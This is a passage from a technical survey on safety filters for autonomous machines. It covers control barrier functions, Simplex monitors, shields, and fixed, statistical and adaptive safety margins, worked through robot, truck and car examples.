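An engineer can build this filter without any idea of how large the error is, but then cannot tell which guarantee applies. The general theorem shows that the original safe set is invariant if the error is below some threshold, and that a larger set is invariant for errors up to a second, higher threshold. Computing either threshold requires knowing how sharply the command varies with the state. Above the second threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee unless the control law has a fixed limit on how fast the command changes with the state. With such a limit, some larger invariant set exists whatever the size of the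 error.

Raising γ₁ and γ₂ does not always make the system safer, because it can make the command so sensitive to the state that a small estimation error causes a large command error. It also makes the machine's behaviour more conservative. In a simulation of a robot in a corridor with a half-width of 1, an ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor at state errors as small as 0.1. With both constants at 2, the robot stayed near the centre line at that error but did not follow its intended path. If the actuators are limited, the stricter condition can also be infeasible.

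The paper compares the two corrections on an invented one-dimensional system that starts slightly outside its safe set. Once the error passed a certain size, Dean and colleagues' filter let the state grow without limit, while the new filter kept it bounded. This is an advantage when a system is already outside its safe set, although the older filter's guarantee only covers starts inside it.

### Adjusting the correction during operation

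Fixed values of γ₁ and γ₂ are too cautious when the state estimate is good and may be too weak when it is poor. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, therefore choose new values at every control step. They tested this on a tracked robot that had to weave round two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot located itself by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation. The error of such an estimate grows between position fixes.

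The odometry software reports its own uncertainty, and the team used the 95 per cent confidence interval as the error bound. At each step, the computer samples possible states within that bound and calculates how much the filter's command would differ between them. It then searches a grid of γ₁ and γ₂ values for the pair that minimises the predicted enlargement of the safe set. On the robot, this took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

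The adaptive filter kept the robot safe. A filter with fixed constants also kept it safe, but braked earlier and strayed further from the path, with a deviation time of 35.8 seconds compared with 16.6 for the adaptive filter. With both constants at zero, the robot fell off the platform after 24 seconds. A third design lowered the constants as h increased, regardless of the current uncertainty. It had been safe in simulation with an error bound of constant size, but violated the safety constraint on the real robot, where the uncertainty varied.

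Unlike the non-adaptive version, the adaptive method needs an error bound. Its guarantee is also weaker than the theorem's, because a finite sample of states can miss the worst one and a 95 per cent interval excludes some errors by definition. If the odometry's reported uncertainty is too low, the filter will also allow for too little error.

### Noise, bias, delay, dropped data and missed objects

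A bound ε on the estimation error covers some sensing failures better than others. Noise scatters readings around the true value, and averaging several readings reduces it but adds some delay. The usual statistical models of noise put no limit on the error in a single reading, so any choice of ε relies on an assumption about how rare larger errors are. At 50 readings a second, two or three a second fall outside a 95 per cent interval on average if the errors are independent.

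Bias shifts every reading in the same direction, like the cart's 30 centimetres. Averaging doesn't reduce it, but a large enough ε covers it.

A delayed reading was correct when the sensor took it, but the machine has since moved. The position error is roughly the machine's speed multiplied by the age of the reading, so an error bound that is adequate at walking pace is too small at motorway speed. If the delay is known, the filter can use its model to predict the current state, leaving only the prediction error.

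Dropped data causes the same kind of error, but the error grows until the next reading arrives, so no fixed ε covers an outage of unknown length. The filter needs a time limit after which it stops relying on the last reading and calls the fallback, which must work without that sensor.

When a perception system misses an object, the filter has no reading of that object to correct. Suppose a car's perception system misses a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead and reports the next obstacle, 140 metres away. The filter then computes h for the wrong obstacle. The resulting distance error is 100 metres, and a filter that allowed for errors that large would hardly let the car move. The methods of Dean and of Nanayakkara and their colleagues rely on the estimate being somewhere near the truth, so they offer no practical protection when an object is missed.

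### How much distance sampling and delay cost

Delays add up along the chain from sensor to brakes. In the simulations in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, scanned twice a second, so a new obstacle could go undetected for up to half a second. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a run time of 40 milliseconds for a LiDAR obstacle detector on a small onboard computer. If the monitor then runs ten times a second, the result may wait another 0.1 seconds.

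The total delay is 0.64 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 12.8 metres in that time, about half its braking distance of 25 metres. If the main controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during the delay, the car also needs more room to stop, and the total loss rises to 18.4 metres. With ten scans a second, the delay would be 0.24 seconds and the loss at constant speed would be 4.8 metres. One dropped scan adds another 10 metres at the slower scan rate and 2 metres at the faster one.

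A certificate can include such delays from the start. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof assistant to verify Simplex systems for drones whose monitor checks the state at least every T seconds. In one of their cases, two drones fly towards each other, each at no more than speed v, and the fallback moves one of them sideways with acceleration A. To keep them a distance D apart, the monitor must switch while the gap is still greater than

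D + 2v(T + √(2D/A)).

The square root is the time the drone needs to move D metres sideways. At 20 metres per second, each tenth of a second added to T, the time between checks, adds 4 metres to the required gap. The proof also requires T to be shorter than the time the sideways move takes. For one drone following another, the team discovered a similar upper limit on T only while constructing the proof. The proofs account for the time between checks, but they assume that a valid check occurs every T seconds, and a late or lost measurement would break that assumption.

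### When controller, monitor and fallback share a sensor

The Simplex architecture tolerates a faulty main controller, but if the controller, monitor and fallback all rely on the same perception system, one fault there can cause all three to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, if the perception system fails to detect a lorry ahead, the main controller drives towards it, the monitor calculates that the road is clear, and the fallback never takes over.

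Sharing a sensor between a controller and its monitor can make the system much less reliable. If the two fail independently, each on one trip in a thousand, both fail on one trip in a million. But if they share a sensor that fails on one trip in a thousand, and its failure makes both fail, the joint failure rate is at least one in a thousand, however good the monitor's software is.

Bansal and colleagues surveyed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and all four involved undetected or ignored obstacles. Their design, Perception Simplex, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, separate from the neural network's. This detector does not try to recognise objects, since a car can avoid something without knowing what it is. If the detector finds an obstacle that the network has missed and the car could hit, the safety layer brakes to a stop.

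The detector works through each column of LiDAR readings from the lowest beam upwards and computes the slope between neighbouring points. It marks the start of an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. On level ground, it provably finds any upright obstacle hit by two beams, and in some cases one hit by a single beam. The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle must be taller to guarantee detection further away. A minimum obstacle height therefore gives a guaranteed detection distance, which together with the car's braking ability gives a maximum safe speed. The guarantee needs a strict bound only on errors that make an obstacle seem too far away, because these can cause a crash, while errors that make it seem too close cause needless braking.

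Bansal and colleagues replace an unverifiable neural network with assumptions that an engineer can list. Each beam must return from the first solid thing it meets, which excludes very transparent or absorbent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit, which for one of the sensors means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, and data must arrive on time and without loss. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A sensor with a range of 75 metres in clear weather would therefore have a range of 7.5 metres in haze. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only from about 11 metres per second or less, even with no delay. The car must also detect that its range has shrunk, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

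Synergistic Simplex addresses the needless braking. The original safety layer brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes because it has no information about lanes, and safety standards normally forbid it to take such information from a neural network. Bansal and colleagues allow this if the graph of dependencies between functions has no path in either direction between the function supplying the information and the network's obstacle detector. This rules out any function that feeds the obstacle detector, since its faults could then reach both the detector and its backup. Lane detection meets the condition, so the safety layer can use lane positions to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane and only release the throttle for those in the next lane.

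The experiments injected faults by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. In ten runs per design with an obstacle parked in the car's lane, the car hit it every time under the unprotected network and never under either Simplex design. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never collided under any design, but it finished its route in only one of ten runs with the original safety layer, compared with seven of ten with the new one. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent a route planner the missed obstacle's position, and the planner steered the car round it in 29 of 39 runs.

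The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails too, the borrowed information can disable the safety layer. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault directly causes a system failure, f₂ the probability that an unguarded obstacle fault causes one, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is f₁ under the old design and f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂f₃ under the new one. The size of the increase depends on these three probabilities, although the paper describes it as marginal. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of failure rises from 10 to about 50 per cent.

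The two faults may also occur together more often than the word "independent" suggests. In the test system, a single network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Neither output feeds the other, so the faults meet the paper's definition of independence, but a dirty lens or heavy rain could degrade both outputs. The safety layer also relies on LiDAR, and the analysis assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still. The simulations took place in clear daylight. Both designs thus protect against a perception algorithm that misses an obstacle visible in the sensor data. Protecting against a failed LiDAR would require a second kind of sensor, an addition left for future work in the original design.

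### Shields that cannot see the state exactly

A shield looks up the risk of each action in a table of states, so it too depends on knowing the current state. In the earlier example, holding speed had a risk of 0.03 in the reported distance band, below the threshold of 0.05. Suppose the risk is 0.3 in the next band closer to the obstacle, and the car is in that closer band 10 per cent of the time when perception reports the further one. The risk of holding speed is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.057, which is above the threshold. The shield still permits the action because it uses the risk for the reported band, even though every number in its table is correct.

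One remedy is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the agent might be in, and to average the risks using these probabilities before comparing the result with the threshold. This average still underestimates the risk if perception stays poor, because the table of risks assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, which would require knowing its state.

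A stricter shield permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations, and there can be none. For example, a car that might be just short of a railway line or already on it should brake in the first case and accelerate in the second, so either action could be dangerous. A barrier filter has the same problem when it is uncertain whether a command raises or lowers h. To avoid such situations, the designer has to compute safety for sets of possible states instead of single states, and a model with only 20 states has more than a million such sets. Even this calculation covers only states consistent with the perception system's output. If that system reports with certainty that the road is empty, the belief includes no state with a pedestrian, and the shield permits the car to drive on.

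## Safety margins fixed in advance or estimated from data

An engineer who expects the model to be somewhat wrong can add a margin to the filter's condition, making it stricter than the model alone would require. The margin has to be at least as large as the effect of the error, so the engineer needs a figure for an error that may not have occurred yet. Some designs take that figure from a worst case fixed in advance, and others estimate it from measurements.

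### Why a margin must cover the error

A filter that runs on a computer checks its condition in steps. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the condition as

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state).

Here c is the margin, which is zero or positive, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that limits how much of h the machine may use up in one step. Let the barrier loss Y be the amount by which h at the real next state falls short of the prediction, or zero if it does not fall short. Then

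h(real next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − Y

≥ (1 − γ)h(current state) + c − Y.

As long as Y stays at or below c, h at the next state is at least (1 − γ) times its current value, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. Errors that raise h do no harm, so a car that brakes better than its model predicts has no barrier loss.

The second line also bounds the violation when the margin is too small. If the loss exceeds c by at most e at every step, h never falls below −e/γ, which is the stepwise version of the bound −δ/α from input-to-state safety. Suppose the cart's filter runs ten times a second with γ = 0.1, roughly equivalent to α = 1 per second, and a slope pushes the cart towards the line at 0.5 metres per second, or 5 centimetres per step. With a margin of 5 centimetres, the cart comes to rest at the line. With 3 centimetres it ends up 20 centimetres over, and with no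 margin it ends up half a metre over. A margin that covers only part of the error therefore still reduces the violation, provided that some available command always meets the stricter condition.

### Margins for the worst case

The most direct approach is to bound the largest error the machine could meet and set the margin to match. Jankovic's robust barrier functions, which Trakas and colleagues cite for the rule that the margin must exceed the model error, date from 2018. In a worst-case design of this kind, the barrier condition has to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. If a disturbance of size D lowers dh/dt by at most w(x)D, the condition becomes

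r(x) + g(x)u − w(x)D ≥ −αh(x),

where r is again the rate of change of h with no command and g is the effect of each unit of command. For the cart, this is u ≥ −αx + D. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) allows for a disturbance that depends on the commands so far, though not on future ones. A controller that stays safe against every such disturbance also stays safe in any gust or on any slope within the bound, however it varies over time.

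The machine then behaves as if the worst disturbance were always present. With D = 0.5 and α = 1, the cart stops half a metre short of the line on a level rail. A larger bound also shrinks the safe set. If a disturbance could cancel 6 of the car's 8 metres per second squared of braking, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second would be 100 metres. If it could cancel all 8, the safe set would contain no moving car.

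With limited actuators, a large margin can also rule out every command. Suppose the cart's motor can move it at up to 1 metre per second and the engineer allows for a push of 1.2 metres per second, a margin of 12 centimetres per step. The condition is then u ≥ 1.2 − x, and no available command satisfies it within 20 centimetres of the line. The filter needs another rule for choosing a command there.

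The problem starts further from the line. At 20 centimetres, driving away from the line at full speed just satisfies the condition. But if the push really is 1.2, the cart is at 18 centimetres one step later, where no command satisfies it. No position on the rail is safe against a lasting push stronger than the motor, yet the filter finds an allowed command everywhere beyond 20 centimetres, so an engineer who tested it only in the middle of the rail would see no problem. The designer therefore has to show that an allowed command exists in the current state and in every state the disturbance could lead to.

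### Margins that grow near the edge of the safe set

A constant margin restricts the machine even when it is far from danger. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) introduced a margin that varies with h. In a simulation of an automated truck, a filter with no margin let h become negative. A filter with a constant margin kept h positive but made the truck hang back even at a steady speed, which would probably have encouraged other drivers to cut in.

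The follow-up took the method to a real truck. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, require

r(x) + g(x)u ≥ −αh + g(x)²/ε(h), with ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh).

A smaller ε means a larger margin. If λ = 0, ε is the same at every distance from the edge of the safe set. If λ is positive, ε shrinks as h falls, so the margin is small far from the edge and grows as the machine approaches it.

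To see what this guarantees, suppose that the real command differs from the intended one by at most δ. The error lowers dh/dt by at most |g|δ, and completing the square shows that g²/ε − |g|δ is never less than −εδ²/4. The margin thus cancels all but εδ²/4 of the error, whatever the value of g. It follows that h never falls below a level h*, which solves

h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4α).

This level is always below zero when there is any error, so the theory limits the size of a violation but does not rule one out. Alan and colleagues illustrate the use of λ on a simulated inverted pendulum. Settings with λ = 0 and λ = 12 both gave h* = −0.1, but the one with λ = 12 let the pendulum come closer to the edge of its safe set before the filter pushed it back.

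### The truck tests

The truck was a heavy tractor unit without a trailer, steered by a person. It received the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio. In the filter's model, the truck's acceleration equalled the commanded acceleration. The barrier function was the gap between the vehicles minus a required distance that depended on both speeds. This distance was about 21.5 metres when both vehicles travelled at 16 metres per second and 2 metres when both stood still. To make the runs comparable, the team recorded one hard braking manoeuvre and replayed it to the truck as the lead vehicle's motion.

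The filter without a margin kept h positive in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the road. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, and its real acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 metres per second squared. Alan and colleagues rounded this error up to 4.5 and used it as δ, rather than trying to model the brakes. They then tested nine settings of the margin with three runs each.

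| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed lower limit h* (m) | Lowest h measured (m) | Extra following distance at steady speed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −151.9 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.6 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
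| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.6 | −0.9 | 3.1 |

Five of the nine settings kept the truck in its safe set throughout, and the worst violation among the other four was 1.3 metres. A margin therefore offset most of the loss of safety caused by the unmodelled brake system.

The guarantees are much weaker than the measured results. With λ = 0, they allow the truck to be tens or hundreds of metres too close, which is meaningless for vehicles about 25 metres apart. Alan and colleagues rightly prefer the settings with a positive λ, but even the best guarantee, −3.8 metres, does not rule out a collision, because the required gap at standstill is 2 metres. The guarantees also don't predict which setting works best. The setting with the strongest guarantee had the worst measured violation, and one with a guarantee of −151.9 metres never came within 3 metres of the edge.

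A likely reason is that h* describes an error that stays at its worst size, while the truck's error came from slow brakes and soon passed. Braking early helps most against slow brakes, so a margin that is already large at a distance works well. The team also measured the error with the uncorrected filter in control, and a filter that brakes earlier produces a different error. A value of 4.5 was reasonable for one braking manoeuvre by one unladen truck, but the tests don't support using it for a loaded trailer or a wet road.

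### Doing without a bound

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, try to avoid choosing a disturbance bound at all. They add a term that grows without limit as h approaches zero, so that the condition in its simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −αh + β/h.

However strong the push, the term outweighs it at some distance from the edge, so the engineer doesn't need to know the push beforehand. For the cart with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the filter stops the cart 32 centimetres from the line if nothing pushes it, 15 centimetres under a push of 0.5 metres per second, and 10 centimetres under a push of 0.9 metres per second.

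However, the proof requires actuators without limits. Under a push of 1.2, the cart would stop 8 centimetres from the line if the motor could supply 1.2 metres per second, but with a limit of 1 the cart goes over. The term is also undefined at the line, so the paper replaces β/h with β/(h + σ), where σ is a small constant. The term's largest value is then β/σ, at the line, and the paper advises taking the disturbance's known upper bound into account when choosing σ. The practical version of the filter therefore depends on a known bound again. The paper's own tests are two simulations, one of adaptive cruise control.

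### What statistical margins assume

If nobody can state a trustworthy bound in advance, an alternative is to run the machine and measure the model's error. But those measurements come from past states and commands, and the margin has to hold for future ones.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses measured errors to predict the error at any other state, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and grows away from it. The engineer can set the margin to a few standard deviations. Trakas and colleagues point out that this relies on the model being well calibrated, meaning that real errors fall inside the stated range as often as the model predicts. Calibration depends on an assumption about how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. If the engineer assumes slow changes, the standard deviation is small between two nearby measurements, even if the rail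 has a short steep stretch between them.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from measured errors without assuming a shape for their distribution. The engineer sorts the errors and uses one of the largest as the margin. With 99 measurements and a target of 95 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If a new error comes from the same distribution, it exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 5 per cent, averaged over possible sets of measurements.

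A filter's own actions tend to break that condition. On the earlier rail that steepens near the line, the push rises from 0.4 to 1.2 metres per second between 50 and 30 centimetres from the line. If an engineer starts with a cautious margin of 12 centimetres per step, the cart settles 80 centimetres from the line. Every loss measured there is 4 centimetres, so conformal prediction gives a margin of 4 centimetres, however many measurements the engineer takes. Those measurements are accurate, but they cover only where the cart goes under the old margin. With the new margin, the filter lets the cart move closer and enter the steep stretch, where the push is stronger than the motor, and the cart crosses the line and keeps going.

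Trakas and colleagues describe two partial remedies. One, from earlier work, is to collect a large new set of independent runs each time the margin changes. The other is to widen the margin to allow for a limited shift in the data, which requires further regularity assumptions. Online versions of conformal prediction instead adjust the margin after every step so that the share of exceedances (steps on which the loss is larger than the margin) settles at the target. This controls only the average, so a target of 10 per cent over 1,000 steps allows 100 exceedances in a row next to an obstacle.

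### A robot dog on a slippery slope

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested on a real robot a margin estimated from samples. It treats the disturbance as random and requires the barrier condition to hold at each step with probability at least 1 − p. Random disturbances with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise, eventually take the machine out of its safe set whatever the controller does, so the guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps. Over H steps, the probability of staying safe is at least (1 − p)^H. With p = 0.1 and 20 steps, this lower bound is only 12 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent over 20 steps, p must be at most about 0.0005.

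The team gives several ways to meet the requirement without knowing the distribution. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. Another, the scenario approach, accepts a command only if it would have been safe under every disturbance in the sample. In simulations of a robot in a corridor with a half-width of 0.5, the Hoeffding method needed 3,252 samples and the scenario approach needed 113. The theoretical limit was very conservative in this case, since it allowed 88 per cent of simulated runs to become unsafe over 20 steps and far fewer did.

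These margins can also leave the filter with no allowed command. The Hoeffding version became infeasible when the standard deviation of the sideways disturbance reached 0.13 per step, and the scenario version at 0.21. A version that used only the mean of the disturbance and an upper limit on the change in h became infeasible at 0.03. In general, the methods with the fewest violations became infeasible at the lowest noise levels.

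In the physical test, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, had to walk along a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered with slippery plates, on a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide. The model did not include the slope. The robot consistently slid out of its safe set both without a filter and with a filter that assumed zero disturbance. The team then recorded the disturbance over 5,000 steps on the course and used the data in the Hoeffding version of the filter. Mestres and colleagues report that the robot then succeeded "on 4/5 of the tested rollouts" and that violations were smaller and less frequent.

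The improvement over the uncorrected filter is clear, but the success rate is uncertain. If there were only five runs, its 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 28 to over 99 per cent. The conditions were also favourable, because the data came from the same ramp as the test, so the margin never had to cover a new surface, and an external camera system supplied the robot's position, which removed most of the sensing error. The theory assumes that disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every state and time, but slips on a ramp probably depend on the robot's foot placement and speed, both of which the filter changes.

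### Testing a margin while the machine runs

The e-value method of Trakas and colleagues addresses the problem that the filter changes its own data. The robot starts with a large margin, c_max, that the engineer knows is sufficient, and the engineer lists smaller candidates. After each step, the computer calculates the barrier loss by comparing the real next state with the prediction, then updates each candidate's evidence, a number that starts at 1. In the paper's worked example, a loss within the candidate margin multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and a larger loss multiplies it by 0.55. The test accepts a candidate when its evidence reaches 20.

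The two factors come from the formula 1 + ½(0.1 − Z), where Z is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and 0.1 is the risk that the engineer wants to rule out. If the loss exceeds an inadequate candidate with a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. For any higher risk, it is less than 1. The evidence for an inadequate candidate therefore behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair or losing game, who by Ville's inequality has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 times the starting sum. An e-value is evidence of this kind, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

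The evidence reaches 20 after 62 steps in a row without an exceedance, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. Each exceedance undoes about 12 clean steps. At these settings, the evidence tends to grow only if exceedances occur on fewer than about 7.5 per cent of steps, so the test may never accept a candidate with a true risk of 9 per cent. At a steady risk of 5 per cent, the paper's formula gives an average of at most 185 steps to acceptance.

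The calculation has three properties that conformal prediction in its usual form lacks. It remains valid when the steps depend on each other, because it uses the probability of an exceedance given everything that has happened so far, including the command just chosen. The engineer can look at the evidence after every step and stop at any time without weakening the result. Testing many candidate margins at once doesn't increase the chance of a false acceptance, because whenever the test accepts a margin it also accepts every larger one.

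Acceptance, however, supports only the claim that the risk was below the limit at some moment during the test. In the paper's example, which uses simulated share prices, the loss is the fall in price during a day. The test accepted a margin of 2.3 per cent on day 725, after 21 exceedances, and the risk of exceeding that margin later rose above the limit again.

To use an accepted margin, the filter must therefore allow for the risk having risen since the test. Trakas and colleagues assume that the increase is at most

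L₁ × (change in state) + L₂ × (change in command) + Δ,

where Δ covers changes in the disturbance itself. They test candidates against a stricter limit than the one they need, for example 25 instead of 30 per cent, and use a candidate only while the possible increase is no more than the difference. Otherwise, the filter returns to c_max. New tests begin at regular intervals, so that recent data can replace old results.

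### What the maze simulations show

The team simulated a wheeled robot in a maze of walls and cones, with 200 runs for each method and a risk limit of 30 per cent per step. One version of the e-value method used the same limits on rising risk for every candidate margin. A refined version calculated tighter limits from the shape of the nearest obstacle. The comparison included two online methods related to conformal prediction.

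| Margin | Average size (% of c_max) | Steps that violated the barrier condition (%) | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% at some step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at c_max | 100 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22 | 15.8 | 99.5 |
| Quantile tracking | 50 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| E-values, general limits | 97 | 0.1 | 0 |
| E-values, limits from obstacle shapes | 52 | 7.4 | 0 |

With no margin, the robot violated the barrier condition on 24.9 per cent of steps. A violation means that h fell faster than the condition allows, not necessarily that the robot collided. The e-value method met the guarantee in its theorem. The two online methods, quantile tracking and the refined e-value method, had almost the same average margin and almost the same share of violations, but they differed in when the risk occurred.

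Almost all the benefit came from detailed knowledge of the obstacles, without which the filter operated at or near c_max most of the time. Even with this knowledge, the average trip shortened only from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds, while violations rose from zero to 7.4 per cent of steps.

### The assumptions that remain

The e-value method needs no calibration data and no known disturbance distribution, but it still relies on two figures from the engineer. The first is the margin c_max. Trakas and colleagues assume that c_max covers the loss at every state and always leaves an allowed command, as worst-case designs like Jankovic's also require. All candidates are smaller than c_max, so the method can only correct a bound that is too cautious. If the real error is larger than c_max, the test may correctly reject every candidate, and the filter will then fall back on c_max, which is too small. The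 assumption could not fail in the simulations, because the programmed disturbance never exceeded c_max.

The second figure is L₁, the limit on how fast risk can rise. On the steepening rail, the risk that the loss exceeds 4 centimetres goes from 0 to 1 as the cart moves from 50 to 30 centimetres from the line, so L₁ must be at least 5 per metre. With an allowance of 5 percentage points, the filter could then use the smaller margin only within 1 centimetre of where it had tested that margin, and the cart would stay at about 80 centimetres under c_max. That is the right outcome, but it depends on the engineer knowing that the rail might steepen. With L₁ set to 0.05 per metre, the filter would allow the smaller margin all the way to the line, and the cart would cross it, as it did with conformal prediction.

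The paper derives these constants from limits on how sharply the real dynamics can vary, which requires knowledge of the same system whose model is in doubt. For the maze, it used the known geometry, maximum disturbance and limit on how fast the disturbance distribution could drift. Lower constants improve performance, so engineers have a reason to set them optimistically, but Trakas and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the constants are too low.

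Even when both assumptions hold, a risk of 30 per cent per step adds up quickly. The paper bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. With a 20 per cent allowance for false acceptance, as in the main maze setting, the bound reaches 100 per cent five steps after the filter could first use a smaller margin. The bound is loose, since most exceedances don't take the robot out of its safe set, but the theorem gives no stronger guarantee for a whole run.

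A stricter risk limit would help, but it would require more data. The risk per step must be about 1 in 100,000 to add no more than 1 per cent to the probability of leaving the safe set over 1,000 steps. Even with the fastest update the method permits, the evidence would reach 20 only after some 300,000 consecutive steps without an exceedance. At ten steps a second, that is more than eight hours of driving, and the robot would use c_max throughout.

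## Filters that adapt their model during operation

A margin adds distance to cover the model's errors but does not change the model. The measurements that reveal an error also show its direction and size, so a filter can instead use them to correct its predictions.

For the cart, let p be the speed at which the push carries it towards the line (p = −d in the earlier notation), and let p̂ be the computer's current estimate of p. The filter then requires

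u ≥ −αx + p̂ + σ,

where σ is a small margin. While this condition is active, the cart moves according to

dx/dt = −αx + σ + (p̂ − p).

This is the earlier equation with the estimation error in place of the push, so σ has to cover only that error. If the estimate is exact and there is no margin, the cart stops at the line under any push weaker than the motor.

Engineers obtain such estimates in four main ways, which respond differently to a sudden change. Suppose α is 1 per second and the cart rests near the line under a push of 0.2 metres per second, which then jumps to 0.8. With no correction, the cart would end up 80 centimetres over the line.

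### Unknown constants in a shrinking range

Parameter adaptation assumes that the model's equations have the right form but contain unknown constants, such as a drag coefficient or the slope of the rail. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) introduced the first adaptive barrier functions. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the original condition never let h fall, so the machine could move away from the edge of the safe set but not toward it. A revised condition applied only in a strip along the edge, where it could cause chatter. Their example is in effect the cart under a steady push. The motor does nothing outside the strip, so the cart drifts in. The estimate then rises until the motor overcomes the push and drives the cart back out, where the motor stops again.

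Their own design lets h fall as usual but keeps the machine out of a strip of width ϑ²/(2Γ), where ϑ is the largest possible error in the estimate and Γ is the adaptation rate. A wrong estimate can lower h by at most that much before the adaptation compensates. If the engineer knows only that p is between 0 and 0.9 metres per second, the strip is about 40 centimetres wide for Γ = 1 metre per second squared and 4 centimetres for Γ = 10. Lopez and colleagues advise against simply raising Γ, because very fast adaptation has well-known side effects.

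This adaptation rule protects h but does not necessarily find the true constant. For the cart, it just raises p̂ to the top of the allowed range. Lopez and colleagues therefore add set-membership identification, which discards every value inconsistent with the measurements. If the push is 0.2 and the measurements determine p to within 0.1, the range shrinks from 0–0.9 to 0.1–0.3. A filter that allows for the highest remaining value would then stop the cart 10 centimetres from the line, compared with 70 centimetres before the measurements. New measurements can only remove values, and Lopez and colleagues prove that the filter stays safe as the range shrinks.

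That proof holds only if the constants do not change. When the push jumps to 0.8, new measurements are consistent only with values from 0.7 to 0.9, which do not overlap the old range of 0.1 to 0.3. If the software then keeps the old range, the cart settles half a metre past the line.

An empty range shows that something has changed, but a smaller jump can pass unnoticed. If the push rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the new measurements allow 0.25 to 0.45, and the combined range is 0.25 to 0.3. This narrower range looks more certain but excludes the true value, and the cart settles 5 centimetres over the line. Restoring the original range after a change would include the true value again, but the proof covers only ranges that shrink. The cart may also already be inside the strip that the wider range requires, because the narrow range let it move closer to the line.

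*High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2022) uses an error bound that decays over time instead of a set. The computer stores short stretches of past motion and adjusts its estimate of the model's constants to fit them. The remaining error is at most ϑ·exp(−γ∫λ dt), where ϑ is the initial bound, γ is the adaptation gain and λ measures how well the stored data determine all the constants together. If a car has only driven at one speed, its data cannot separate drag from slope, so λ is zero and the safety margin based on the bound keeps its initial size. With varied data, the margin shrinks towards zero. It keeps shrinking even after the constants change abruptly, because the formula does not account for such changes.

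The earlier adaptive designs, including that of Lopez and colleagues, handle only unknown constants in the part of the dynamics that does not involve the command, as *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) notes. They do not cover the car's weak brakes, because braking strength multiplies the command. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) extends the approach to such errors, again with a set that only shrinks. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) allows for a bounded disturbance as well as unknown constants. For actuators that respond late, *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) shows that any violation is at most proportional to the lag, if the lag is short enough and the filter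 has a suitable margin.

### Disturbance observers

A disturbance observer estimates the total effect of everything the model leaves out, without separating the causes. Let b be that effect on dh/dt, which for the cart is −p. In the version by Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, the computer keeps a running prediction of h, based on the model and the current estimate b̂. It then sets b̂ to k times the gap between the real h and the prediction, where k is the observer gain. The estimate therefore follows

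db̂/dt = k(b − b̂).

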